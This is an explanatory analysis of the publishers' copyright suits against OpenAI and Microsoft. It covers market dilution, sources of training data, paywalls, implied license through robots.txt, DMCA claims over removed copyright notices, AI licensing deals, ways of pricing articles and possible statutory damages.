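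The $6,800 figure shows that imitation news is cheap to write, but not that anybody reads it. It also includes only the cost of writing, and a site that covers last night's news still needs a reporter or somebody else's article. To prove dilution, the publishers would need to show that people read these sites instead of newspapers, or that advertisers spend money on them that would otherwise have gone to newspapers.

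Competition for advertising is the more plausible way for news publishers to lose money. Advertisers often buy space through automated systems that place ads across many sites, so a site with few loyal readers can still collect some of the money. This would hurt local newspapers that depend on advertising more than it would hurt the Times, which has millions of subscribers.

The publishers would also have to connect the harm to the copying done for training. If a site's owner pastes a new Chicago Tribune story into a chatbot and asks it to rewrite it, the harm comes from that use, not from training on old stories.

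OpenAI argues that dilution is not a harm the law recognizes. Matthew Sag agrees that it is a poor basis for a copyright claim. In his *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), he argues that individual owners' rights are badly suited to addressing speculative harms to a whole group, although he accepts that some indirect substitution for a work's expression may count. Authors Alliance worries that the theory would spread beyond AI. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, quotes its warning that a legal rule "does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". If crowding a market counts as harm, the owner of an old work could use the same argument against people who learn from it or reuse parts of it without AI.

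### The study that the book authors withdrew

The most detailed evidence of dilution comes from the book market. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 14,419 self-published works of fiction sold on Amazon. They ran the full text of each book through AI detection software and matched the results to daily sales records.

The software attributed more than 25 percent of the text to AI in 20 percent of the sampled books, which earned only 11.3 percent of the revenue. These books' share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by mid-2026. Over roughly the same period, the number of books selling in a given quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew about 9-fold, so the average book earned less.

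That last comparison is weaker than it looks because the sample includes only books published since January 2023. It starts almost empty, so it would have grown quickly even if authors had released the same number every quarter. Older books that still sell a few copies also bring down the average.

A second comparison avoids this problem by counting only each book's preorders and first three months of sales. In seven of eight genres, books with no detected AI text earned less in 2025 than in 2023. The exception was the group containing fantasy and horror, where AI-written books had arrived latest and were least common. Dilution would produce this pattern, but the study is observational, so other changes in those genres could also explain it. The results also depend on how well the software recognizes AI text.

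The authors suing OpenAI cited this study in their case, which Stein is hearing alongside the newspapers' suits. On September 23, 2026, the companies asked him to exclude the study, saying the authors' lawyers had paid for it without disclosing the payment. The authors and the researchers denied that in sworn statements. On October 2, the authors said they would no longer rely on the study.

Stein granted the companies' motion four days later in a one-paragraph order, noting that nobody opposed it, according to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026). The order also struck a supplemental report by another of the authors' experts. OpenAI's website presents the episode as a case of undisclosed funding, but Stein did not rule on who paid for the study or whether its findings were correct. He also did not bar the newspapers from arguing dilution.

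Even if the study had been in evidence, the newspapers would have had trouble applying it to their own market, because news stories are less interchangeable than romance novels. Someone who wants to know why the city kept unsafe buses on the road needs an account of that story. A comparable study of news could track the readership and advertising income of local newspapers as AI-written sites appeared in some towns and not in others.

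## Did the companies have permission to copy?

OpenAI and Microsoft mostly argue that they didn't need permission, because fair use covers copying that the owner never agreed to. OpenAI also argues, as a fallback, that publishers in effect permitted some of the copying by leaving their websites open to its software. The publishers say they had refused permission. They also say OpenAI got some articles in ways that should count against its fair use defense.

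### Where the training articles came from

OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on WebText, a dataset of pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had upvoted. According to PPC Land, OpenAI built a larger version, WebText2, for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In its *Third Amended Complaint*, the Times alleges that OpenAI and Microsoft gave its articles "particular emphasis" when they built their models. OpenAI answers that it collected text from a wide variety of websites and did not target news. Both accounts could be accurate, because Reddit users often link to the Times, and a dataset of pages they recommended would contain many of its articles even if OpenAI had not singled them out.

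Starting with GPT-3, OpenAI also used Common Crawl's archive of web pages. The publishers say they never authorized the archive, and that Common Crawl's terms require users to follow the terms of the websites it copies. If so, OpenAI could not treat an article's presence in the archive as permission to use it. OpenAI replies that the data was subject to Common Crawl's policy on robots.txt, the file that lists which of a website's pages automated crawlers may fetch. By this argument, a publisher could have used that file to keep its articles out of the archive.

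OpenAI also says it used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' domains, according to PayAuthors. But the publishers' experts say the company trained on millions of their articles. OpenAI may have added the blocklist after training its earlier models. Many of the copies may also have come from other websites that had republished the articles, and the blocklist would miss those.

The publishers allege that OpenAI had another source, which they could not have known about. PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026) reports their claim that Microsoft gave OpenAI a copy of Bing's index from 2019 to 2022, under the code name Project Taxi. Microsoft then allegedly built and ran a crawler for OpenAI called Project Mango and told its staff to keep it secret.

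Stein has not ruled on these allegations. If they are true, they weaken any argument that publishers consented by leaving their sites open. A newspaper lets Bing's crawler in so that people can find its articles on Bing. That doesn't imply that Microsoft may give the copies to another company for training. A publisher also can't refuse a crawler by name if it doesn't know the crawler exists.

The clearest written terms cover the New York Times Annotated Corpus, which contains more than 1.8 million articles, nearly everything the newspaper published from January 1, 1987 to June 19, 2007. OpenAI obtained it from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language data to researchers. The license allowed only non-commercial linguistic education, research and technology development.

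OpenAI denies that it fine-tuned GPT-3 on the corpus, that is, trained the model further on those articles after pretraining. The denial covers only one model and one kind of training, so it doesn't rule out other uses that the license might forbid. But most of the copying the Times alleges can't have come from the corpus, because most of the Times works at issue are older than anything in it.

### Paywalled articles

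In 2011, the Times introduced a metered paywall, which lets people read a limited number of articles before they have to subscribe. According to the publishers, an OpenAI researcher told Greg Brockman, now the company's president, about "a hack to get around nytimes paywall". *New revelations in human & AI 'Fair Use' data tug of war* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Brockman replied, "ah nice". The publishers also cite testimony by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that companies should license paywalled content.

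The exchange with Brockman is embarrassing for OpenAI, but it does not show that the company used the hack to collect training data. The researcher may only have been describing a way to read an article. OpenAI told Stein that it did not bypass paywalls.

That denial could be accurate even if OpenAI trained on paywalled articles. On some news sites, the server sends the whole article, and code in the reader's browser then hides it from people who haven't subscribed. Common Crawl's scraper saves the page without running that code, so its archive can contain the full text. So OpenAI could have obtained the article about the city's buses by downloading the archive, without getting around a paywall itself.

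According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*, the technology consultant Alan Chapell used the word "eviscerates" about an OpenAI executive's message that the company's products largely replace publishers' work. Davies and Guaglione's headline instead applies the word to a paywall violation's effect on the fair use defense. Chapell said that evidence of deliberate circumvention would create a more serious problem for OpenAI. A lawyer who also spoke to Digiday thought the unsealed documents were damaging but did not completely change the case, because courts have found some AI training transformative.

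Evidence of circumvention could hurt OpenAI even if its later use of the works was fair, because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids some ways of getting around technical barriers to copyrighted works. However, the DMCA claim that OpenAI is asking Stein to reject is about copyright notices, not paywalls.

The evidence could also affect the fair use defense. In the Anthropic case, Judge Alsup ruled that training was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. A judge who reasoned the same way could hold OpenAI liable for how it acquired paywalled articles and still find that training on them was fair use.

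According to Lowenstein Sandler, the Copyright Office's 2025 report treated the source of training material as a central fact in deciding whether the training was fair. But the Justice Department wants Stein to consider acquisition separately. Under its approach, proof that OpenAI had got around the Times's paywall would support a claim over acquisition but would not count against training.

The publishers also point to tools that outsiders built on OpenAI's platform, with names such as Bypass Paywall and Remove Paywall. On its page about the lawsuit, OpenAI complains that the Times demanded 20 million private conversations partly to look for users trying to get around the newspaper's paywall. These tools have mattered less since August 2026, when Stein dismissed the claims that the companies had contributed to their users' infringement. The publishers now need evidence about what OpenAI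 and Microsoft did themselves.

### How Browse fetches a page

OpenAI's argument that it had permission concerns Browse. As in the example of the bus article, the system first sends a query to Bing, and the model chooses the results that look relevant. Bing takes those results from an index that Microsoft's own crawler, bingbot, builds. By OpenAI's account, the process then continues like this:

1. OpenAI's software requests the chosen pages, identifying itself as ChatGPT-User. OpenAI says it set up this agent to obey robots.txt.
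2. If a website sends its page, the system selects a limited excerpt with relevant information.
3. The model combines facts from several pages into an answer with links. OpenAI says that users do not see the excerpts and that it limits how many words from one source can appear.

A website can ask ChatGPT-User to stay away by adding two lines to its robots.txt file, one naming the crawler and the other listing the pages it should not visit. This works only if the crawler complies. A website can also use a hard block, in which its server rejects the crawler's requests. OpenAI published its bots' internet addresses to make this easier.

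### Whether leaving a site open gives permission

OpenAI announced its ChatGPT-User agent on March 23, 2023, and explained how to block it. Times employees discussed the announcement on April 1. The newspaper waited nearly a year before blocking the agent, and it imposed a hard block in April 2024. The Intercept blocked the agent in January 2024.

OpenAI argues that it could infer the publishers' consent to any copies it made before they blocked its crawlers, because they had known how to refuse and chosen not to. Lawyers call permission inferred from conduct an implied license. OpenAI says that search engines have copied the web on the same basis for decades and that the publishers use web scrapers themselves. To show that blocking was neither obscure nor especially difficult, it cites Reuters Institute research, which found that 48 percent of the most widely used news websites in ten countries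 were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023.

The publishers reply that copyright is not an "opt out" system, according to PayAuthors. They say they objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing. They are right about the general rule, since owners do not have to post a notice to keep their copyright. Their terms of use are also a reasonable way to refuse, because although a simple crawler can't interpret them, the people who operate it can read them before running it.

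OpenAI relies on Field v. Google, a 2006 decision by a federal judge in Nevada. Blake Field posted his writing on a website and sued Google for offering users cached, or stored, copies of the pages. Field knew he could prevent this by adding a standard tag to the pages, but he left it off. The judge held that he had given Google an implied license.

The Times resembles Field in one important way. Its employees knew about OpenAI's agent, and the newspaper did not promptly block it. But the Times charges for its articles, whereas Field gave his writing away and wanted Google to copy it so that he could sue.

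Associated Press v. Meltwater, decided in 2013 by a judge in Stein's court, is more helpful to the publishers. Meltwater copied news articles from the web and sent excerpts to paying customers. It argued that websites had permitted this by not using robots.txt to block its crawler. The judge rejected the argument partly because it would make copyright owners responsible for preventing unauthorized copying. She also thought that owners could not use robots.txt to specify which uses of a page they allowed.

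OpenAI says the second reason does not apply to Browse. Meltwater had offered no expert testimony about robots.txt, while OpenAI created separate agents for different purposes. A publisher could therefore refuse ChatGPT-User without refusing OpenAI's training crawler, or the reverse. This answers the judge's technical point well, but not her objection to putting the burden on the owner. Stein does not have to follow either decision.

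The talks over showing Times material in ChatGPT also weaken OpenAI's case, because a company negotiating for permission can't easily infer that it already has it. If the Times made its objections clear when it first approached OpenAI in April 2023, an implied license would cover at most a few weeks of copying.

The argument may also cover only a small share of the alleged copies. By OpenAI's count, nearly all of them were Bing search snippets, and OpenAI did not request those pages from the publishers' websites. An entry refusing ChatGPT-User would probably not have stopped Bing from supplying the snippets, so the lack of one is weak evidence that publishers agreed to them. OpenAI could still defend the snippets as fair use because they are short.

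The implied license is one of OpenAI's weaker defenses against the Times. It could be stronger against a publisher that knew about ChatGPT-User, left it unblocked and never objected. The public version of OpenAI's brief doesn't show when most of the other plaintiffs blocked ChatGPT-User, so outsiders can't tell how many fit that description.

### The missing copyright notices

A web page usually shows an article's author and copyright notice along with its text. The publishers allege that OpenAI's software removed the notices from more than 99 percent of the articles in the case. The DMCA forbids companies from intentionally removing this information if they have reasonable grounds to know that doing so will help or conceal infringement. Damages range from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. At the minimum rates, removing a notice could cost OpenAI more than three times as much as infringing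 the article's copyright.

OpenAI says the removal of bylines and copyright notices was a side effect of extracting readable text, not deliberate, as the publishers allege. A model trained on raw web pages would mostly generate code, so OpenAI's scripts keep the main block of readable text. They may omit a byline or copyright notice that appears elsewhere on the page.

The 99 percent figure fits both sides' accounts, because a script written to delete copyright notices would remove nearly all of them, and so would a script that kept only the body of each article. The publishers therefore need evidence of purpose, such as source code or internal messages. OpenAI says its code contains rules for finding text to keep, not notices to delete.

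A binding precedent favors OpenAI on this point. In McGucken v. Shutterstock (2026), Shutterstock had removed identifying data from every image uploaded to its site. The Second Circuit ruled for the company because the evidence indicated that it did this mainly to avoid computer viruses and the spread of personal information. OpenAI's explanation is similar, although Shutterstock was hosting pictures and OpenAI was preparing articles for its own use.

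Even if OpenAI removed the notices on purpose, the publishers have to connect the removal to infringement. One of their theories is that the removal helped OpenAI train its models. If Stein finds that training is fair use, this theory fails, because the removal would have helped a lawful use. Judge Chhabria rejected a similar claim against Meta for that reason.

The publishers' other theory is that removing the notices concealed infringement. They say that if OpenAI had left the notices in the training data, ChatGPT might have repeated them along with copied passages, and users would have known who owned the text. OpenAI replies that the publishers' experts ran no experiment to test this. Its own expert examined 68 alleged repetitions of articles and concluded that a user would have recognized the source in 63 of them. That supports OpenAI, though a notice might have helped in the other five.

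In November 2024, another judge in the same district dismissed a similar suit by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet, ruling that they lacked standing because they had not shown the concrete injury a plaintiff needs to sue. The plaintiffs now before Stein are asking him to decide only three elements of their claim without a trial, so a ruling for them on all three would not be enough to win the claim.

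## Is there a market for licenses, and what would a fair payment be?

The publishers say that they have lost license fees as well as readers because of OpenAI and Microsoft. The companies answer that the publishers had no right to charge those fees and so could not have lost them.

### When a missing fee counts as harm

Judge Stein has to decide whether the Times is more like a theater, which loses money when someone sneaks in without a ticket, or a homeowner who would like to charge passersby for looking at the garden but loses nothing when they look for free. If he assumed that the companies owed the newspaper a fee and then counted the missing fee against fair use, he would be reasoning in a circle, because they owe a fee only if their use wasn't fair.

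The Second Circuit faced this problem in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc*, a case about photocopying. Texaco employed 400 to 500 researchers, and the two sides agreed to let one of them, chosen at random, represent the rest. The publishers picked eight journal articles from his files. Chief Judge Newman (1994) noted for the majority that the researcher had never had occasion to use five of them.

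Texaco could easily have paid for the copies. Publishers had set up the Copyright Clearance Center in 1977 to sell photocopying licenses, and by 1991 it was earning about $27 million a year. The court counted the lost fees against Texaco, but only because they came from a market that was "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". One judge dissented and called this reasoning circular. The majority thought it would be circular only if the existence of a license decided the case by itself. They treated it as one consideration among several, because copying is harder to excuse when the copier had a convenient way to pay.

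The trial judge in that case was Pierre Leval, who later wrote the Google Books opinion. Texaco argued that the publishers' profits were rising. He replied that an owner need not show it "has been reduced to poverty by the defendant's copying", only that it would have earned significantly more without the copying. His trial opinion doesn't bind Stein, but it is a good answer to OpenAI's evidence that the Times is growing.

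In 2006, the Second Circuit narrowed the Texaco rule. A publisher had failed to agree on a fee with the owner of Grateful Dead concert posters, and printed small images of them in a history of the band anyway. The court found the use transformative and refused to count the lost fee as market harm, although the publisher had paid for other images in the same book. OpenAI relies on this decision for the rule that owners can't block a fair use just by selling licenses for it.

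Whether lost fees count therefore depends heavily on the first fair use factor. Stein will probably disregard them if he finds training highly transformative, but if he finds that it serves much the same purpose as the articles, Texaco applies and the fees count. The court's TVEyes ruling counted lost licensing revenue against a somewhat transformative service, which suggests that the fees may count even if the publishers narrowly lose the first factor.

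Both California judges who ruled on training refused to count lost training fees. Alsup wrote that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to exploit the market for training licenses. Chhabria said it was irrelevant whether that market existed or was likely to develop. Their position fits the Grateful Dead decision, since both had already found training highly transformative. It is harder to reconcile with Texaco, where a working market for licenses helped decide the case.

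The book authors suing OpenAI rely on Texaco in a brief that the Authors Guild (2026) posted. They count more than 120 publicly disclosed licenses between content owners and AI companies, and put total spending on books for AI training at well over $1 billion. They add that the Copyright Clearance Center now offers AI licenses. The spending total is weaker evidence than the number of licenses because it includes compensation for past use, some of which may have been paid to end lawsuits.

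OpenAI replies that a market for licenses to train on individual books makes little economic sense. It cites a 2014 decision from Stein's court about a lawyer whose briefs Westlaw and LexisNexis had added to their databases. The judge found no potential market for licensing the briefs, because arranging each license would have cost too much.

That argument is much weaker against a newspaper with six million articles than against a novelist with three books, because one contract can cover the newspaper's whole archive. Publishers were also selling archives long before chatbots. According to The Media Copilot, Rob Kelly, who tracks AI licensing deals, once ran a business that sold a feed of a million magazine articles to LexisNexis, Bloomberg and Dow Jones.

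The publishers' main difficulty is that the older models came out before the known licensing deals. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and the earliest news partnerships on its list date from 2023. For the older models, the publishers would have to argue that a market was likely to develop and use the later deals as evidence.

### What AI companies pay now

The largest deal with a widely reported price is between OpenAI and News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal and other papers. It is worth $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year. That is small next to News Corp's revenue, but Kelly calls such income "gravy" because the publisher has already paid for the articles. He argues that $50 million in profit could be more than most of News Corp's publications earn.

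Amazon's fee to the Times is smaller, at $20 million to $25 million a year, according to a July 2025 report in the Wall Street Journal. Neither company announced the figure. The fee is less than 1 percent of the Times's current annual revenue. Divided among the half a million works the newspaper produces each year, it comes to $40 to $50 per work, while the average work costs about $4,000 to produce. The actual price per work is even lower, because the license covers more than each year's new work.

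Kelly's list begins with an earlier deal between the Times and Google, reportedly worth $100 million over three years. He thinks the Times learned from it what its content was worth, and that this helps explain why the newspaper sued OpenAI so quickly. But the deal also covered marketing and subscriptions, so it is a poor guide to the price of AI rights.

In 2024, the vast majority of announced deals included training. By Kelly's count, about 40 to 50 percent now focus on it, as buyers pay more for content that a chatbot uses when it answers a question. In *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, Pachal (2026) gives the plausible reason that few companies want to build a system for buying training rights that a court might declare free within months.

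Some deals now compensate publishers partly by sending them customers. Yelp's agreement with OpenAI puts a button in ChatGPT's answers that lets someone looking for a plumber request a quote through Yelp. Kelly predicts that the Times will settle with OpenAI before OpenAI goes public, on terms that let the newspaper sell subscriptions, games and recipes inside ChatGPT. Such terms would suit the Times better than money alone, because it wants direct relationships with its readers. They would also make a fair price harder to identify, because the deal's value would depend on how many people subscribed.

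Large deals may be becoming rarer. A publishing executive said at a recent event in London that talks with AI companies had all but stopped (Pachal, 2026, *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*). Katya Gorchinskaya, a media consultant who has built a database of AI use in newsrooms, considers the market for deals with model makers effectively closed. This evidence is two people's impressions rather than a count of deals, and companies may just be waiting for Stein's ruling.

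AI companies and their suppliers still want the articles themselves. People Inc., which publishes People and Investopedia, says tens of thousands of different bots try to copy its pages each day. It blocks all but 38 of them. The Financial Times found that one trial account had tried to open about a million articles in eight hours, using 700,000 internet addresses.

Much of the money goes to data brokers, companies that copy web pages and sell access to them. One estimate puts their market at about $1 billion. A broker called Exa charges $1 for the full text of 1,000 pages. At that rate, all six million Times articles in the lawsuit would cost about $6,000, while the newspaper spends roughly $4,000 to produce a single new one. Exa's price reflects the cost of fetching and delivering a page, so it is a poor measure of what the right to use an article is worth. But it limits what a publisher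 can charge if buyers think they can safely use a broker instead.

Another explanation for low prices, which Pachal attributes to the media writer Brian Morrissey, is that most content isn't unique enough. A chatbot needs only one good enchilada recipe, so the owners of a thousand recipes will compete until the price is close to zero. An investigation that nobody else has published should sell for more, but its exclusive value may last only until other newspapers report the same facts, which they are free to do.

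### Charging by the page or by the answer

Several companies have built systems to let publishers charge AI companies without negotiating a contract with each one. TollBit, which says more than 7,000 publisher sites use its technology, sends a bot to a page where it must pay the site's price or leave. Cloudflare introduced a similar "pay per crawl" service in 2025. Under these systems, an AI company pays each time its bot collects a page, even if no chatbot ever uses that page.

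In July 2026, Cloudflare switched to paying publishers when their content contributes to an AI answer. Its first buyers were Ceramic.ai and You.com, both much smaller than OpenAI. Google and Microsoft are testing similar programs. Cloudflare's program is still a trial, and the company says it wants publishers to be able to accept, decline or negotiate each buyer's request.

The change greatly affects what a publisher should charge. AirOps, a company that studies how websites appear in AI answers, examined more than 548,000 pages and found that only about 15 percent of what ChatGPT retrieves reaches its final answers. A publisher whose pages fit that average would have to charge almost seven times as much per use as per crawl to earn the same amount. But if the bus article proved unusually useful, its owner would earn much more under payment per use.

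But a page ChatGPT doesn't cite may still have helped it write its answer. Pachal cites a study of 1.4 million prompts, which found that the chatbot relies heavily on Reddit for background on a subject but rarely credits it. If publishers were paid only for citations, an AI company could reduce its bill by citing fewer sources. Paying for every page the model reads would avoid this problem, but the company would also pay for pages that turned out to be useless.

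The Copyright Clearance Center had similar trouble with photocopies. Its original plan required companies to report every copy, which some found cumbersome. Texaco joined that plan but reported far less copying than similar companies, and publishers suspected it of underreporting. In 1983, the center began selling unlimited copying for an annual fee, and large companies preferred that arrangement. Software can count pages more easily than a librarian can count photocopies, but publishers still have to trust the buyer's records or find a way to audit them.

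### Ways to set a price

Kopit Levien wants compensation that is "fair and sustainable", which suggests starting with what the journalism costs. The Times spends about $2 billion a year. If ten AI companies split a tenth of that equally, each would pay $20 million, close to Amazon's reported fee. The match means little because the one-tenth share is arbitrary, and the cost of reporting gives no reason to choose it over 1 percent or half. A price based on cost would also pay the Times more for an expensive story even if no chatbot used it. Cost is more useful for checking whether a proposed fee could help support a newsroom.

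Comparable deals are the kind of evidence most familiar to judges. In 2001, the Second Circuit held that a copyright owner's actual damages can include the fair market value of a license that the infringer should have bought. Judge Stein could therefore look at what News Corp received from OpenAI and what the Times received from Amazon, then adjust for the size of each archive and the rights each buyer got. This would be difficult because most contracts are secret and cover display and other services as well as training.

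Doubt about the law also distorts these prices. Suppose training rights to an archive would sell for $50 million if the law clearly required a license, but both sides think there is only a 40 percent chance that it requires one. A buyer that considered only the expected fee would offer about $20 million. A buyer that feared huge damages might offer more than $50 million to avoid a lawsuit. The prices in these deals could therefore be lower or higher than what the articles are worth.

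Stein's ruling will also change license prices. PPC Land argues that a win for the publishers would set a minimum price across an industry that has so far set prices in private. A ruling that both training and grounding are fair use would remove most of the publishers' bargaining power.

Payment per use works best for grounding. If a chatbot used the bus article in 50,000 answers and the AI company paid one cent for each, the Times would earn $500, an eighth of the average cost of producing a work. The one-cent price is invented, and a real one would be hard to set because the number of answers doesn't show what each is worth. A contract could add a fixed annual fee, so that the newsroom also earns something from important stories that few people ask about.

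The payment could be a share of revenue, as in India's proposed compulsory license, so that it would grow with the AI company. Kelly and Pachal discussed whether Google or Apple could copy YouTube's system, which pays video makers part of the advertising money their videos bring in. YouTube knows which video a viewer was watching when an advertisement appeared. A chatbot subscription covers help with coding and homework as well as news, so somebody would have to decide how much of the revenue came from journalism. ProRata, a start-up that promises to share revenue with publishers, had not paid any of them as far as Kelly knew in September.

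### Measuring what an article adds to a model

The most principled price for training on an article would reflect how much the article improved the model. A developer could test this by training the model once with the article and once without it, then comparing the results. OpenAI expects the difference to be tiny, since it calls any single work an "infinitesimally small part of the whole".

This test can badly undervalue works that overlap. Suppose the Times and the Chicago Tribune both report the brake scandal, and having at least one of the articles makes the model worth $100 more. Removing either article alone doesn't change the model's value, because the other still supplies the facts. The test therefore values each article at zero, although removing both would cost the company $100.

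A method from game theory, the Shapley value, handles this better. It pays each work the average of what it adds to the training set, taken over every order in which the works could be added. Whichever article comes first, the Times's or the Tribune's, adds $100, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each averages $50, and the two payments add up to the full $100. In 2019, Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed using this method to value training data, and in 2024 Jiachen Wang and colleagues proposed using it to divide copyright royalties from generative AI.

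For news, the method could pay a website that rewrites a story as much as the newspaper that uncovered it. If a third website rewrites the Times's article without doing any reporting, its version could also supply the facts to the model, and each of the three would then receive $33.33. A fair system would need a way to identify original reporting, which can't be done by measuring an article's effect on the model.

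An exact calculation would also require training a model on every combination of the publishers' archives, and with 20 publishers there are more than a million combinations. Researchers instead estimate how a model would change if a passage had counted for slightly more or less in training, a technique called influence functions. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The technique relies on approximations, so a publisher and an AI company could easily disagree about the result when millions of dollars depended on it.

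The Times and the AI companies would also have to agree on what counts as an improvement in a model. If the models did not need news to generalize, as the publishers argue, the Times's articles might add almost nothing to scores on a test of general language ability, but they could add much more on questions about the history of New York.

Dividing the money by amount of text is far easier but cruder, because it values a paragraph of investigative reporting the same as a paragraph of spam. If the Times's six million articles average 1,000 tokens each, they make up about 0.03 percent of an 18-trillion-token training set. A company that set aside $1 billion for everyone whose text it used would owe the Times about $335,000. This is why a newspaper would rather negotiate alone than accept the same rate per token as the rest of the web.

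None of these methods produces a single correct price. For grounding, payment per use with an annual minimum seems the most workable, because the system can record which pages it fetched. For training, comparable deals are probably the best evidence, since nobody can yet measure an archive's contribution reliably enough to price it.

### What a court could award

If the publishers win, they can ask for statutory damages, so Stein and a jury won't need to choose among these methods. The usual range is $750 to $30,000 per work. For willful infringement, the maximum is $150,000 (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

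In its *Third Amended Complaint*, the Times says the companies owe it "billions of dollars in statutory and actual damages". Its 6,030,928 articles in the case span the years 1928 to 2024, or 35,430 days, so they come from at most about that many daily issues. The possible totals are:

| What counts as one work | Number | At $750 each | At $30,000 each | At $150,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An article | 6,030,928 | $4.5 billion | $181 billion | $905 billion |
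| A daily issue | 35,430 | $27 million | $1.1 billion | $5.3 billion |

Counting by article makes every total about 170 times larger, and OpenAI opposes it, according to PayAuthors. The Second Circuit has considered the same question about music albums, which can also be compilations. In 2010, it allowed only one award per album where the owners had issued their songs together. In 2016, it allowed one award per song where record companies had also sold the songs individually.

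The Times has a good argument for counting recent articles separately, because each has its own web page. The argument is weaker for older articles, which first reached readers as parts of a printed newspaper. OpenAI points out that two-thirds of the Times's works in the case appeared before 1981. If Stein counted articles separately only if they were first published after the newspaper went online in 1996, no more than a third of the works would qualify. The minimum would then be at most about $1.5 billion, plus up to about $19 million for the older issues.

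Leval's opinion in Texaco helps the Times somewhat with the older articles. The journal's publisher had registered its copyright in whole issues, and Texaco argued that it had copied only a small part of each. Leval treated every article as a separate work and said that registering by issue was just a convenience. But he was deciding how much Texaco had copied, not how to calculate damages.

Registration rules could remove many articles from the total. An owner can generally collect statutory damages only if it registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of publication. OpenAI disputes both the ownership and the registration of millions of the publishers' articles. A freelancer, for instance, may have kept the copyright in a piece that the Times printed. An owner that can't collect statutory damages for an article could still have a claim, but it would have to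 prove an actual loss or the company's profits from copying the article.

The Times must also prove copying article by article. It proposed a strict matching test only for its request for a ruling without trial, and articles that fail the test would go to a jury. OpenAI says the publishers' experts connect only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million asserted works to training. If the same proportion held for the Times, about 3.5 million articles would remain, and the minimum would fall from $4.5 billion to $2.6 billion.

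Even the low end of the per-article range is far above any market price. Six years of Amazon's reported fee would total $120 million to $150 million, or about 3 percent of the $4.5 billion minimum. Congress set statutory damages partly to deter infringement, so they don't have to match a license fee. But the minimum applies to each work regardless of length, so when someone copies millions of short works, the total can bear no relation to the owner's loss. Judges can reduce an award that is grossly out of proportion to the wrong, so an award of $905 billion is not realistic.

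### What Anthropic paid for books

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claim over its library of pirated books. The settlement covered about 482,000 books, at roughly $3,000 each before lawyers' fees. A jury could have awarded statutory damages of anywhere from about $360 million to $72 billion for the same books, so the settlement was four times the minimum and about 2 percent of the maximum.

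Registration can greatly affect how many books a settlement covers. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, but the settlement covered only about one book for every 15 copies because it left out duplicates and books that their owners had not registered in time.

At $3,000 per article, based on the rate in Anthropic's settlement, the Times's claim would be worth about $18 billion, but the comparison is poor. Anthropic paid to settle piracy claims after Judge Alsup had ruled that training itself was fair use, and the settlement did not license future training. The publishers accuse OpenAI of getting around their paywalls, but much of the text in its training data came from pages anyone could open.

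Books are also much longer than articles. For a 90,000-word book, $3,000 is about 3 cents a word. At that rate, the 1,200-word bus article would bring in $40, and six million articles of the same length about $240 million. That is more than six years of Amazon's fee, but far less than the $4.5 billion the Times could claim at the statutory minimum.
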